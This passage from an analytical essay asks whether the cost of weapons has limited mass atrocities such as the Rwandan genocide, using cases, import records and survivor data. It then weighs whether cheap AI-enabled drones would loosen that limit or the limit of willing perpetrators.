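# Whether weapon cost limits mass atrocity, and what AI weapons change

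## What is being asked and how to test it

Mass atrocity is large-scale, deliberate violence against civilians, including genocide. Since 1900 it has killed more people than battle has. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) puts the toll of organised killing campaigns against civilians at between 80 million and 200 million, compared with 34 million soldiers killed in the battles of the twentieth century. States did most of this killing, but rebels, militias and terrorist groups also did some.

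Mass killings have often been carried out with simple tools. In Rwanda in 1994 the killers used mostly machetes and clubs, and the machete is a farm tool that most Rwandan households owned (Verwimp 2006, *Machetes and Firearms*). Yet campaigners against autonomous weapons warn that cheap drones will make mass killing easy, as in their 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*. If people could carry out a genocide with tools they already owned, the price of weapons was not stopping them, and a cheaper weapon should change little unless it relieves some other shortage. Drones may relieve a shortage of people willing to kill, since a machete needs a person to swing it, and that person can refuse.

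Whether AI weapons raise the risk of atrocity depends on what has limited killing until now. Economists have a reasonably good method for working out which of many limits matters, and we can apply it here with some care.

### The terms

The U.S. government's *Atrocity Assessment Framework* (2015) defines mass atrocity as large-scale and deliberate attacks on civilians. It treats atrocity as distinct from armed conflict but notes that the two usually occur together. Lawyers and diplomats use a related term, atrocity crimes, which covers genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes in the United Nations' *Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2016).

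Genocide is legally defined by intent, as acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The size of the targeted part still matters. The United Nations office that advises on preventing genocide interprets "in part" to mean a part substantial enough for its destruction to affect the group as a whole (OSAPG, 2010).

Mass killing is the broader category, because its victims can belong to any group. Valentino (2013), in *Final Solutions*, defines it as the intentional killing of a massive number of noncombatants, with a threshold of 50,000 deaths within five years. Other scholars set the threshold much lower. Leader Maynard lists one of 5,000 deaths in a campaign and another of 1,000 deaths a year, uses 10,000 a year when a number is needed, and concedes that any line is rather arbitrary. The choice of threshold matters more for weapons than for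 most subjects. A weapon that let a small faction kill 3,000 people in a year would add a case to a dataset built on the lowest threshold, but not to Valentino's list.

A perpetrator is someone who took part in an attack meant to kill or seriously injure civilians, whether or not they personally used violence. Complicit people are the larger group of everyone whose cooperation a killing campaign needs, including killers, guards, commanders, clerks, informers, suppliers and technicians. Refusal means declining to take part, whether by open disobedience, delay, desertion or changing sides.

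An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon. A remote operator usually steers it, and it need not contain any AI. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An AI targeting system is software that proposes people or places to attack and leaves the attack to humans or other weapons. "AI weapons" here means autonomous weapons, AI targeting systems, and armed drones that rely on AI. A slaughterbot, named after the film, is a small, cheap autonomous drone that hunts individual people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and prominent critic of such devices, calls them scalable, meaning that their owner can increase the effect by launching more of them without adding people in proportion.

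### Binding constraints

The method comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked why countries that had carried out many recommended reforms often still grew slowly. They answered that a poor economy has many problems at once, but only a few of them matter much at any given time. A binding constraint is the limit whose loosening would change the outcome most, while loosening any other would change little.

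They measure how tightly a constraint binds by its shadow price, which is the change in the outcome for each unit by which somebody loosens that one limit. A limit with a shadow price of zero is slack. In their model the welfare of the average person, *u*, responds to the size of a distortion, τⱼ (a tax, say, or a restriction on borrowing), as follows:

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

Here λⱼ is the shadow price, so shrinking the distortion by a small unit directly raises welfare by λⱼ. The sum collects the knock-on effects on other distorted parts of the economy, where μˢ and μᵖ are the values that society and private agents put on an activity. Those effects can help or hurt, and Hausmann and colleagues think most of them are nearly impossible to work out in advance. They therefore advise reformers to target the distortion with the largest λ, because its direct effect is most likely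 to outweigh any harmful knock-on effects. The most conspicuous obstacle may not have the largest λ. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing if firms have no projects worth borrowing for.

A vaccination drive is a simple example. The depot can supply 3,000 doses a day, 2,500 people come to the clinics each day, and 20 nurses can each give 60 injections a day. The number of injections given each day is the smallest of the number of doses, the number of people who come, and 60 times the number of nurses. Here it is 1,200, the most the nurses can give.

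Another 1,000 doses would add no vaccinations, so the shadow price of a dose is zero. One more nurse would add 60 vaccinations. Halving the price of the vaccine would add none unless the manager spent the savings on nurses. With enough hiring, the limit becomes the number of people who come. Forty-one nurses can vaccinate 2,460 people, the forty-second adds only 40 more, and the forty-third adds none, because the clinics are by then vaccinating everyone who comes and the drive needs publicity.

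Now suppose a new injector lets each nurse treat 120 people a day. An accountant would class it as equipment, along with the doses, but it raises the daily total from 1,200 to 2,400 by easing the limit on staff. A new tool can therefore save many more people even if tools were never in short supply.

Economists look for the binding constraint in order to loosen it, whereas anyone trying to prevent mass killing wants every limit to hold. A new weapon is dangerous to the extent that it loosens a limit that now binds. Nothing in the clinic example can substitute for a nurse, but killers can often substitute one means for another, in which case several limits may have shadow prices above zero at once. As in economics, loosening one limit can also affect others. Leader Maynard notes that mass killings sometimes prove disastrous for those who commit them because they antagonise other states, as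 happened to the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979. A weapon that made killing easier but more visible might loosen one limit and tighten another.

The binding constraint can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues read the crash as a sign that weak institutions, which had done little harm at first, became the binding constraint as the economy grew.

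### Four tests

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, turned the idea into a way of working. Their four tests appear in MCC's *Constraints Analysis*, a guide from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency that uses them to choose what to fund. In plain words:

1. Is the thing scarce and highly valued?
2. Does the outcome move when the supply of the thing moves?
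3. Do people pay, or run risks, to get around the lack of it?
4. Do those who need it least do best?

The reasoning is easiest to see in Hausmann and colleagues' comparison of Brazil and El Salvador. Both countries saved and invested little in the 1990s, but low savings held back growth only in Brazil. Brazil's overnight interest rate, after inflation, was over 30 percent in 1998. Its economy grew when foreign lending eased and slowed when it tightened. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates among 16 Latin American countries. When its emigrants began sending home much more money, Salvadorans' own saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise.

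MCC warns that a low quantity of something does not by itself show that supply is limited, because demand may be low. A country with little lending may lack credit, or it may have few people with a reason to borrow.

If weapons limited a past atrocity, the signs would include killers who paid high prices for arms, waited for them or improvised substitutes. Other signs would be killing that rose after a delivery and fell after an embargo, and campaigns that grew when they needed few arms but stalled when they needed many. If the limit was willing people, the signs would be bounties, threats against reluctant conscripts, a search for outsiders to do the killing, and killing that slowed wherever people refused.

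The use of machetes in Rwanda is less conclusive on these tests than it looks. MCC illustrates the fourth test with camels, which thrive where there is no water, and hippos, which do not. Killing with farm tools is like the camel because it does not need guns. A great deal of it may mean that the killers had no use for guns. It may also mean that guns were scarce and the killers worked around the shortage, in which case guns were a constraint on something, though perhaps only on the method. Rodrik's rule that a constant cannot explain a change (*The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, 2013) helps a little. Machetes were in Rwandan homes before 1994, so their presence cannot explain why the killing started when it did.

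Rodrik concedes that nobody can be certain of having found the binding constraint, and that the signals depend on the analyst's own model of how the economy works. He defends the method because it makes people state their assumptions. Anyone who recommends a remedy must believe that a particular constraint is the binding one, and others can then ask for the evidence.

Every killing campaign needs some means of killing, but it is easy to mistake a necessary input for a binding constraint. Finance is necessary for production, and *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, reports from more than a decade of practice that a suspected shortage of finance is often hard to disprove. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Santos and Hani, explains that workers' skills are a binding constraint only when they are scarcer than the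 other inputs that must go with them. By the same reasoning, weapons are a binding constraint on atrocity only when they are scarcer than the other things a killing campaign needs. The evidence on atrocity is also thinner than the evidence on growth, because there are fewer cases, nobody publishes the price of recruiting willing killers, and perpetrators have reasons to destroy their records.

### What might hold killing back

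Seven limits are worth testing.

| Limit | What it covers | What loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent at the top | Leaders' decision that killing civilians serves their ends | A hardline faction gains power in a crisis |
| Weapons | The means of killing and their resupply | Arms become cheaper or easier to get |
| Willing people | Enough participants who do not refuse | Pay, propaganda, threats, or a machine that does a person's job |
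| Organisation | Command, transport and coordination | An army, police force or party takes on the task |
| Information on victims | Knowledge of who and where they are | Registers, informers, surveillance |
| Access to victims | The ability to reach them and stop them leaving | Control of territory and borders |
| Outside resistance | Armed defenders, foreign states, peacekeepers | Defenders lose, or outsiders stay away |

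Each limit may affect any of four outcomes: whether killing starts, how many people die, how fast they die, and by what method. Much confusion about weapons comes from mixing up these outcomes.

There is reason to doubt that a shortage of arms has kept states from starting mass killings. Every state at war has weapons, but Leader Maynard cites research by Alexander Downes and Kathryn McNabb Cochran which found that states targeted civilians in between a fifth and a third of all wars. He adds that most periods of war and upheaval pass without mass killing. Something other than arms must separate the wars with mass killing from the rest. This argument does not apply to small groups, which may want to kill on a large scale but lack the weapons.

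A regime can change how it kills without changing how many people die. Stanton, in *Final Solutions*, a book review that shares its title with Valentino's book, points to the Armenian genocide, in which the Ottoman authorities killed people by deporting them into the Syrian desert. That is a form of deprivation, meaning killing by siege, starvation or the denial of medicine and shelter. A regime may turn to deprivation because it has few bullets, but it may also prefer that method when it has plenty.

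The speed of killing matters mostly when somebody might intervene. Without intervention, a slow campaign and a fast one can end with the same number of dead, but if a foreign army arrives after three months, the toll depends on the pace of killing until then. Stanton thinks that about 5,500 well-armed soldiers with firm orders to intervene could perhaps have prevented the Rwandan genocide, but the United Nations pulled out. A faster weapon would leave any such force less time to act.

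### Why leaders order mass killing and others join in

Scholars disagree about the causes of mass killing, and each account points to a different limit.

Valentino treats mass killing as a strategy. Leaders resort to it to keep power, win a war or remove what they see as a threat, and a fairly small group usually sets it going. He thinks ethnic hatred and undemocratic government matter much less than most people assume. If he is right, anything that makes killing less expensive or less politically risky could lead some leaders to choose it. Stanton objects that leaders can choose rational means to an irrational end. Jews threatened Germany only in Hitler's fantasies, so strategy alone does not easily explain why the Nazi leadership wanted them gone. He also objects that five of Valentino's eight cases are political killings and only three are genocides under the legal definition, which tilts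 the evidence towards a political explanation.

Leader Maynard gives the deciding role to ideology, in the form of ordinary thinking about security taken to an extreme rather than utopian fanaticism. Leaders come to believe that certain civilians are dangerous and guilty of crimes, and that there is no alternative to killing them. His example is again the Armenians. Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia in the First World War. Other European empires had similar worries about their minorities but did not try to annihilate them, so the strategic situation cannot be the whole explanation. If he is right, cheaper weapons would do little to start a killing campaign, because price was never what made leaders hesitate.

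Situational accounts stress the pressures on subordinates, such as orders, bureaucratic routine and the wish not to let down their group. Leader Maynard notes that these accounts are compatible with strategic ones, because strategic accounts mostly deal with why leaders begin the killing and situational accounts with why followers take part. Specialists in all these camps reject the popular picture of killers as madmen. Organisations that recruit killers sometimes try hard to keep sadists out. Only a small minority of perpetrators seem to have killed reluctantly under threat of death.

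Scholars disagree about how scarce willing killers are. The psychologist James Waller holds that groups bent on mass murder are never short of executioners. Leader Maynard finds this somewhat misleading. He says states can always mobilise some killers, but how many and how effectively varies, and security forces sometimes turn on their rulers or refuse to attack civilians, as in Iran in 1979 and Egypt in 2011. He also argues that leaders can rarely control the rank and file by coercion alone, with aerial bombing as a partial exception. That exception may be relevant to drones. Perhaps bombing is different because it needs few people and they are under military discipline.

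### Three answers about AI weapons

People who argue about AI weapons often disagree about what limits mass atrocity, without saying so. They give three main answers, and more than one could be right because a militia and a government may face different limits.

One answer is that AI weapons matter because they are cheap. On this view, the cost of capable weapons has prevented poor states, militias and terrorist groups from carrying out mass killings, and drones at consumer prices remove that barrier. This is true only if some groups already had the intent, people and access, and lacked only affordable weapons. Genocides carried out with farm tools are strong evidence against this for states, but much less so for a group of fifty people. A weaker version remains plausible even for states, because a government that saves money on weapons can spend it on recruits.

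Others think AI weapons matter because they need fewer complicit people, not because of their price. Nobody has to persuade, pay or threaten an autonomous weapon, and it will not desert. This argument requires that willing people were scarce in at least some past cases, so that refusals hindered perpetrators. It also requires that the new weapon removes more people than it brings in, since the technicians who maintain it and the clerks who supply its data are complicit too. If Waller is right that perpetrators have never lacked willing executioners, the first condition fails.

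Sceptics argue that AI weapons will not change much. On this view, whether mass killing happens depends on whether leaders intend it or fear outside resistance, and regimes that have decided on it have found enough weapons and enough people to use them. A clear case in which leaders wanted a massacre and their own soldiers' refusal prevented it would count against this view. Iran in 1979 and Egypt in 2011 are the obvious candidates, but in both cases the forces faced crowds of protesters, and the rulers may have wanted the crowds dispersed without wanting a mass killing.

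## Comparing weapon costs, from machetes to armed drones

Judging whether the price of weapons limited a killing campaign requires comparing their total cost with what the perpetrators could pay, and asking what they would have done differently had the weapons cost less. The total cost is little evidence by itself, since even a government that can afford rifles may leave its militia short of them by supplying the army first. Rwanda is a good case for this comparison because survivors recorded how tens of thousands of people died in one part of the country, and investigators later examined the government's purchases.

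### How people died in Kibuye

Verwimp used data that IBUKA, the genocide survivors' organisation, collected between 1996 and 1999 in Kibuye prefecture, western Rwanda. About 200 enumerators gathered the names of the dead. They recorded 59,050 Tutsi victims and, where they could, each person's age, occupation, place of death and the weapon used. At the 1991 census the prefecture had about 474,000 inhabitants, including some 71,000 Tutsi.

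The killers used machetes on 52.8 percent of the recorded victims and clubs on 16.6 percent. Guns, rifles and grenades, which Verwimp groups as firearms, killed 16.5 percent. The weapon is unknown for about one victim in fifteen, and excluding those victims raises every share slightly, to about 57 percent for machetes and 17.7 percent for firearms. Hoes, spears, fire and drowning make up most of the rest. The killers did not have to buy much of this equipment. A national survey in 1984 found at least one machete in 83 percent of rural households, and a hoe or a hack in almost all of them.

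The enumerators had no statistical training, more than half the file's entries lack a date of death, and in two of the nine communes they collected little beyond age, sex and weapon. Verwimp left those two communes out of his main calculations. The overall shares of each weapon are therefore more reliable than any findings about timing.

He then used logistic regression, which estimates how one factor changes the probability of an outcome while holding the others constant, to examine which victims died by firearm. Location had the largest effect. Victims of large massacres, which he defined as those that killed at least 100 people at one location in less than three days, were about 30 percentage points more likely than other victims to have died by firearm. In several of these massacres, 60 to 80 percent of victims died by firearm. Residents of two communes, Mabanza and Rwamatamu, were about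 40 points more likely to die by firearm than residents of a third, Bwakira. Personal traits had smaller effects. People with jobs outside farming were 13 points more likely to die by firearm than farmers, and young adults were more likely to die this way than children or old people.

### What the shortage of bullets changed

Verwimp explains this pattern by assuming that the regime wanted to kill as many Tutsi as possible but was short of firearms and bullets. Killers would then save their ammunition for crowds, where a grenade could kill the most people, and for men who might fight back. The figures fit this explanation, but they also fit one in which soldiers and police held most of the guns and their commanders sent them to the stadiums and churches because a large crowd can fight off men with machetes. Verwimp had no data on how many guns each commune held, so the regression cannot distinguish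 between the two explanations.

Documents from the time make the firearm shortage believable. Human Rights Watch's *Choosing War* describes the 1993 appointment book of Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, who ran the defence ministry's administration. He was planning a "civilian self-defence" force and expected to have firearms for only a third of its recruits. University staff who had proposed a similar force in 1990 wanted it to train with traditional weapons because they were cheaper than guns. So price shaped the plans, at least for the method of killing.

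The cost of bullets could have had only a limited effect on the number of dead. IBUKA's list of the dead equals 83 percent of Kibuye's Tutsi population in the census, or 78 percent after allowing for population growth up to 1994. If bullets had been free, the killers could have killed at most the remaining 17 to 22 percent, and some of those people may have died without anyone recording it.

Comparing communes gives a rough check on whether more guns went with more deaths. After adjusting for age, sex, occupation and date, Verwimp's estimates imply that the odds that a victim died by firearm were about seven times higher in Mabanza than in Gishyita. Yet Gishyita lost 26 percent of all its inhabitants and Mabanza 14 percent. This is weak evidence that guns made little difference to the toll, because Verwimp had no count of Tutsi by commune, and Gishyita may have had more of them.

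Firearms did more to speed up the killing and break resistance. In a 2005 study, *The Use and Perception of Weapons before and after Conflict*, Meijer and Verwimp surveyed 114 households in seven rural localities of Gitarama, a province in central Rwanda. When asked an open-ended question about what firearms had done, people most often answered that they sped up the killing and spread fear. Two-thirds rejected the idea that firearms were the main reason for the genocide. The sample is small and comes from one province, and people were recalling events from ten years earlier.

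Their most telling case is a town they call Tambata, a made-up name that protects the people they interviewed. Several thousand Tutsi had taken shelter at its parish, and the burgomaster, who headed the local authority, organised their defence. Attackers with traditional weapons failed several times because the people inside outnumbered them and had similar weapons. On 21 April the burgomaster's enemies killed him. Men with rifles and grenades then attacked, and killed a large number on the first day. The next day most of the killers used hoes, spears, machetes and clubs to finish off survivors. Within three days most of the people at the parish were dead. The defenders lost the burgomaster just as the guns arrived, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two, but local people thought the attack could not have succeeded without modern weapons.

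At Tambata, a few more rifles greatly changed the outcome. Extra rifles probably made much less difference when killers attacked individuals and families at home or in hiding. Of the Kibuye victims whose place of death Verwimp could classify, 56 percent died outside the large massacres.

Guns also helped to recruit killers. Soldiers at a marketplace near Tambata fired into the air while urging people to attack Tutsi, and one man told Meijer and Verwimp that the guns convinced people the government was behind the killing. A count of bullet victims does not capture this effect.

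### The machete bill

The best-known figure for Rwanda's machete imports is 581 tonnes. The Belgian economist Pierre Galand and the Canadian economist Michel Chossudovsky reported it after going through ministry and central bank records in 1996 to see how the old regime had used foreign loans. Human Rights Watch gives the same weight for import licences requested between January 1993 and March 1994. It assumed that a machete weighs one kilogram and so estimated 581,000 machetes, which is one for every third adult Hutu man and about double the usual imports.

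André Guichaoua, a French sociologist who often served as an expert witness for prosecutors at the international tribunal for Rwanda, doubts the figure. He notes in The Conversation that the table behind it lists businesses with import licences, which do not show that the goods arrived. The table has no imports for 1991 and 1992, which he finds very unlikely, and one entry for shovels is priced at about a tenth of the others, probably because of a typing error. Another table in the same report, apparently of completed imports, gives 366 tonnes for 1991 to 1994, with little change from year to year.

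Guichaoua also assumes a lighter machete, of 600 grams. At that weight, 581 tonnes is about 970,000 machetes and his own figure of 366 tonnes is about 610,000. That is slightly more than the number Human Rights Watch found alarming, but spread over four years instead of fifteen months.

Both numbers are smaller than the stock that Rwandans already owned. In the 1984 survey, the average rural household had just over one machete. If about five people lived in each household, the 7.1 million Rwandans of 1991 made up 1.4 million households with perhaps 1.5 million machetes. Imports of 610,000 over four years would replace each household's machete about once every nine years, which might be ordinary farm demand. Galand disagrees. He told a committee of inquiry that a machete lasts a generation, so the purchases from 1992 on must have been for stockpiling.

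Félicien Kabuga, a businessman close to President Juvénal Habyarimana, imported machetes in 1993, and prosecutors accused him of doing so for the genocide. *Why Kabuga is no longer accused of importing machetes for genocide* (Rugiririza and Ruvugiro, 2021) reports that prosecutors dropped that charge in 2021 but kept the charge that he had distributed machetes and other weapons to militiamen. Stephen Rapp, a former head of prosecutions at the tribunal, explains in the article that an unrelated company made similarly massive purchases at the same time, and that farmers in Rwanda and Zaire needed a great many machetes. Guichaoua's doubt seems right about the imports, which are poor evidence of intent. The lists of "accomplices", the militia training and Bagosora's notes are better evidence, and they do not depend on import figures.

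The dispute hardly matters for the question of cost. Galand's sworn testimony, in the Belgian Senate's *Compte rendu analytique des auditions* (1997), values 580 tonnes of tools at about $725,000, or $1.25 a kilogram. At that price, a 600-gram machete would cost about 75 cents. The underlying records are shaky, so a second price is useful. Most of the shovels and spades in the table that Guichaoua criticises cost between $15,000 and $19,000 per ten tonnes, or $1.50 to $1.90 a kilogram, which would put a machete at 90 cents to $1.14. These figures put the import price of a machete at roughly a dollar, though a farmer in a market would have paid more.

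| | 366 tonnes | 581 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Machetes at 600 g each | 610,000 | 970,000 |
| Bill at $1.25 a kilogram | $458,000 | $726,000 |
| Bill at $1.90 a kilogram | $695,000 | $1.1 million |
| Share of $83 million in declared arms purchases | 0.6–0.8% | 0.9–1.3% |

The $83 million in the last row is what the government declared it spent on arms during the war that began in 1990. Galand thought actual spending was as high as $133 million. By any of these figures, all the machetes imported in those years cost about one percent or less of what the regime spent on arms.

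Free machetes would have released little money for other uses. Galand put the militias at 17,000 to 25,000 men in 1994, so the $725,000 spent on machetes came to between $29 and $43 per man. Average income in Rwanda was then about $200 a year, so this equalled seven to eleven weeks' income. The money would have helped recruitment somewhat, but the organisers were already offering cash, jobs, land and the property of the dead.

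### What the regime could pay for guns

Money was a more serious obstacle to arming civilians with rifles. In 1991 Colonel Nsabimana, who later became chief of staff, proposed giving a gun to one person in every ten households, starting near the Ugandan border and extending the scheme as funds allowed. Covering the whole country would have taken roughly 140,000 rifles. At an assumed $300 each, they would have cost about $43 million without ammunition, which was half of all declared arms spending and more than the regime could easily afford. Bagosora later planned to bring the number of guns in the communes to 5,000, which would have cost $1.5 million at the same price, an amount the regime could certainly afford.

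Political opposition stopped Bagosora in early 1993. He distributed about 500 firearms in the north-west against the orders of the defence minister, James Gasana. When Gasana returned from peace talks and learned of this, he ordered the guns collected, though not all were recovered. According to Human Rights Watch, Bagosora then shelved the plan. Gasana fled the country that July.

The Rwandan government's wider arms spending strained its budget. War costs took 15 percent of the state budget in 1990 and about 70 percent of the state's operating expenses in 1993. In March 1992 the government bought $6 million worth of arms from Egypt. *Blood Money and Geopolitics* gives the terms: $1 million in cash, another million from the sale of 615 tons of tea, and a million a year for four years. Pledging a harvest to buy weapons is one sign that cost limits what a government can buy. But the government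 was also fighting a civil war against the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army, and needed mortars and howitzers for it. The strain is therefore good evidence that the cost of arms limited the war effort, but weaker evidence that it limited the killing of civilians.

Sources disagree even about what the government bought. Seven months after the Egyptian deal, it bought $5.9 million worth of arms from South Africa, including, according to Human Rights Watch, 20,000 rifles. *Arming Genocide in Rwanda* (Goose and Smyth, 1994) itemises the same contract and lists 20,000 rifle grenades but no rifles. Even if the mortars, grenade launchers and 2.5 million rounds of ammunition had been free, the rifles would have cost at most $295 each. Perhaps somebody misread a line of the contract. The difference is large, because 20,000 rifles would have armed four times as many civilians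 as Bagosora wanted to arm.

Some weapons were very cheap. Human Rights Watch's *Arming Rwanda* (1994) quotes a diplomat in Kigali who said two beers would buy a grenade. Goose and Smyth write that Kalashnikov rifles sold in some places for less than they cost to make, as former communist countries emptied their arsenals.

If rifles had cost a tenth as much, the Rwandan regime might have armed every tenth household, broken resistance at places like Tambata sooner, and killed people faster. The death toll could not have risen much in Kibuye, but it might have in Gitarama, where some communes held out for a while and the RPF arrived early. If rifles had been too expensive even for soldiers and police, some of the people who gathered in large groups would probably have survived, though a price rise that large looks more like an embargo than a market change.

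### Cambodia, and the missing statistics

Between 1.5 and 2 million people died under the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. A large share died of hunger, overwork and untreated illness, which required no weapons. The Khmer Rouge had just won a civil war and had plenty of rifles, but at Choeung Ek, an execution ground outside Phnom Penh, guards beat prisoners to death with iron bars and farm tools, partly to save bullets. As in Rwanda, saving ammunition seems to have affected the method of killing more than the number of deaths.

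Two cases in which people killed without expensive weapons cannot show how often a shortage of weapons prevents killing, because campaigns that never started have no death toll to study. A comparison of many countries that measured arms supplies before violence against civilians began would help. When Verwimp wrote, such studies rarely measured small arms, and he complained that they focused on mineral wealth, even though minerals such as diamonds are not used as weapons.

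One reason is that the data were so poor. The United Nations register of arms transfers, which began with transfers made in 1992, covered only heavy weapons and relied on governments to volunteer information. Goose and Smyth found a single entry for Rwanda that year, six howitzers from Egypt. The register omitted the mortars, grenades, rifles and more than five million rounds of ammunition in the two contracts of 1992. No arms register lists machetes. So there is little statistical evidence on whether killing of civilians rises after arms deliveries, which is the most direct test of whether a lack of weapons limits the killing.

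### What drones cost, and compared with what

Armed drones vary in price much more than machetes and rifles do. The drone prices below are rough figures that officials, manufacturers and reporters commonly quoted in 2025. Prices depend on order size and the quality of the camera and radio.

| Weapon | Rough price | How often its owner can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Machete | About $1 (Rwandan imports, early 1990s) | For years |
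| Rifle | A few hundred dollars | For years, with ammunition |
| Small attack drone steered by video link | $400–500 | Usually once |
| Long-range one-way attack drone | $20,000–50,000 | Once |
| Cruise missile | About $2 million | Once |
| Armed drone aircraft that returns to base | $5 million to $30 million | For years, with munitions |
| M1A2 tank | About $9 million | For years, with ammunition |

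Software that finds and follows a target raises the price of these drones because they need a better processor, but the software costs almost nothing to copy once it is written.

Stuart Russell uses this kind of cost comparison in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, where he says that full autonomy creates "cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction" and compares them with a tank that costs around $9 million. He is right that a small drone is much cheaper than a tank, and a one-way drone at $50,000 also costs a fortieth as much as a cruise missile. Armies that destroy vehicles and buildings from a distance have good reason to care about these price differences.

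The killers in Kibuye did not use tanks, and a perpetrator choosing how to kill unarmed civilians at close range would compare a drone with a rifle, a machete or a fire. At $500, a small drone costs 400 to 700 times as much as a machete did, and somewhat more than many rifles. A state could still afford enough drones for a mass killing. In the film *Slaughterbots*, $25 million buys enough to kill half a city. That figure is fictional, but it is less than a third of the arms purchases that Habyarimana's government declared in Rwanda, then one of the poorest countries in the world. If a price like that were what prevented mass killing, many governments would long ago have paid it for other weapons.

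Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which produced a film about slaughterbots, makes a similar claim. In TNW's *‘Slaughterbots’ are a step away from your neighborhood* (2021), he calls these weapons "incredibly cheap" and expects militarily dominant countries to lose the most from them. He then imagines drug cartels buying slaughterbots for the price of an AK-47. This example works against his emphasis on price, because cartels can already buy AK-47s and would not save money by choosing a drone at the same price. Tegmark's own reasons for the choice are that the killer is less likely to get caught and that the drone can fly past a judge's bodyguards.

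Russell's other adjective, "scalable", refers to how many people it takes to carry out a killing, so it isn't about price either. An expensive drone could be scalable and a cheap one might not be. Each of the small drones in the table needs its own operator. Price still matters because nobody can launch a weapon in large numbers unless they can afford that many. Russell thinks the real barrier is mass production, and he wants a treaty with inspections to keep that barrier in place.

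The claim that autonomous weapons are dangerous because they are cheap depends mostly on two other claims, about reach and people. It is strongest where the alternative was an aircraft or a missile.

### Who lacks the money

A government with no air force may be unable to reach people in rebel-held territory. Its soldiers have rifles, but the rebels keep them out. Fighter aircraft would get past the rebels, but they cost tens of millions of dollars and need pilots and runways. Large armed drones would too, but they cost millions each. A cheaper drone with enough range would let such a government attack a town it cannot enter. In this case, cost contributes to one of the seven limits, access to victims, and a lower price loosens that limit. Drone attacks on towns and markets in several current wars suggest that this matters in practice.

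An armed group of fifty men with $200,000 can buy rifles for everyone but not an aircraft. It could also buy hundreds of small drones at $500 each. The Islamic State has used small drones as flying bombs, and somebody tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two exploding drones. In both cases, drones let a weak attacker reach a target protected by guards or soldiers.

A group of fifty that wanted to reach Valentino's threshold of 50,000 deaths would lack almost everything it needed: organisation, control of territory, information about victims, and protection from the police and army. It would also have to replace its drones constantly, and a supplier or customs service might notice. Cheap drones could plausibly let such a group kill dozens or hundreds of people it could not otherwise reach, which would count as an atrocity. The group could carry out a mass killing only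 if the drones also did the work that would otherwise take thousands of people.

Drones save the most money for states whose soldiers are expensive. A militia that paid a guard $200 a year, the average Rwandan income in 1993, and gave him a $300 rifle would spend $500 on him in the first year, the price of one small drone. It would spend only $200 on him in each later year, while the drone can be used only once. Where a soldier costs $50,000 a year, the same drone costs less than four days of his pay. But states with such expensive soldiers already have aircraft and missiles, so a shortage of affordable weapons was hardly what restrained them.

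### Where the comparison goes wrong

The most common mistake in comparing weapon costs is to count only the purchase price. This leaves out the cost of training people to use the weapons, of weapons that fail or are captured or stolen, and of ammunition, fuel and other supplies.

Training takes time and can expose a plan. The Rwandan army bought 2,000 rocket-propelled grenades in March 1992, which take a lot of training to use, and later hand grenades, which take little. An elected judge told Meijer and Verwimp that the army had taken young men away for about a month of weapons training and sent them home as supposedly unfit, and that these men were the first to receive guns during the genocide. Survivors of the Tambata massacre said that some attackers learned to shoot during it. Machetes required no training. A small drone is harder to use than a rifle, and its pilot also depends on a working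 radio link. Autonomy would reduce the piloting, but someone would still have to prepare and launch the drone and supply the data it uses to choose a target.

Losses can multiply the price of a weapon. Some Rwandan officers opposed arming civilians because many civilians had run away at the first danger and left their guns for the RPF. The cost per arrival of a single-use drone is its price divided by the share that reach their targets, so if one in four gets through, a $500 drone costs $2,000 per arrival. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military technology, told Breaking Defense that jamming, microwaves, nets, other drones and ordinary bullets all work against small drones, and that people will invest more in such defences as the threat grows. An attacker would lose fewer drones against a village without these defences, so the same weapon is cheaper to use against civilians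 than against soldiers.

Supply matters most when an attacker wants to sustain an attack. At Gatwaro stadium in Kibuye, where Verwimp's dataset lists 3,477 victims from the communes with usable data, a French officer concluded that soldiers and militiamen had fired until they ran out of ammunition. A drone campaign would need a steady supply of batteries, motors, explosives and replacement aircraft, most of which come from factories the attacker doesn't control.

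Rwanda's own revenue would have been a poor guide to what its government could spend. Galand told the Belgian Senate that foreign lenders were covering 90 percent of the country's balance-of-payments deficit. The lenders forbade spending the loans on arms, but the loans freed other money for that purpose. Officials presented the same invoice to several lenders and budgeted military trucks as civilian transport, and militiamen collected fuel coupons from the health ministry on Saturdays. In February 1993, when the RPF broke through in the north, France delivered up to 20 tons of arms a day.

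## Counting the people who took part in past mass killings

People who kill with machetes usually depend on others to find the victims, surround them or block the road. It is harder to work out how many people a mass killing needs than how much its weapons cost. Some scholars put the number of perpetrators in Rwanda in the tens of thousands, while government officials have spoken of three million, which is more than the whole Hutu population aged 18 to 54 at the time.

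*How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus 2004) shows how easily a fixed ratio of killers to victims produces an estimate of the number of perpetrators. If there were a million victims and two or three attackers killed each one, there were two to three million perpetrators. If there were 500,000 victims and the average perpetrator killed ten, there were 50,000. Human Rights Watch had already rejected any such formula in *Numbers*, because a soldier firing into a crowd may have killed dozens or hundreds of people while elsewhere a whole group with clubs killed one person.

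Straus counted attackers by place instead. He included only people who joined attacks on civilians, so he left out anyone who went on a night patrol or looted a house unless their group also attacked people. He included attacks on Hutu who opposed the genocide but not killings of civilians by the RPF. His count covers 6 April to 19 July 1994.

### From 210 confessions to 200,000 perpetrators

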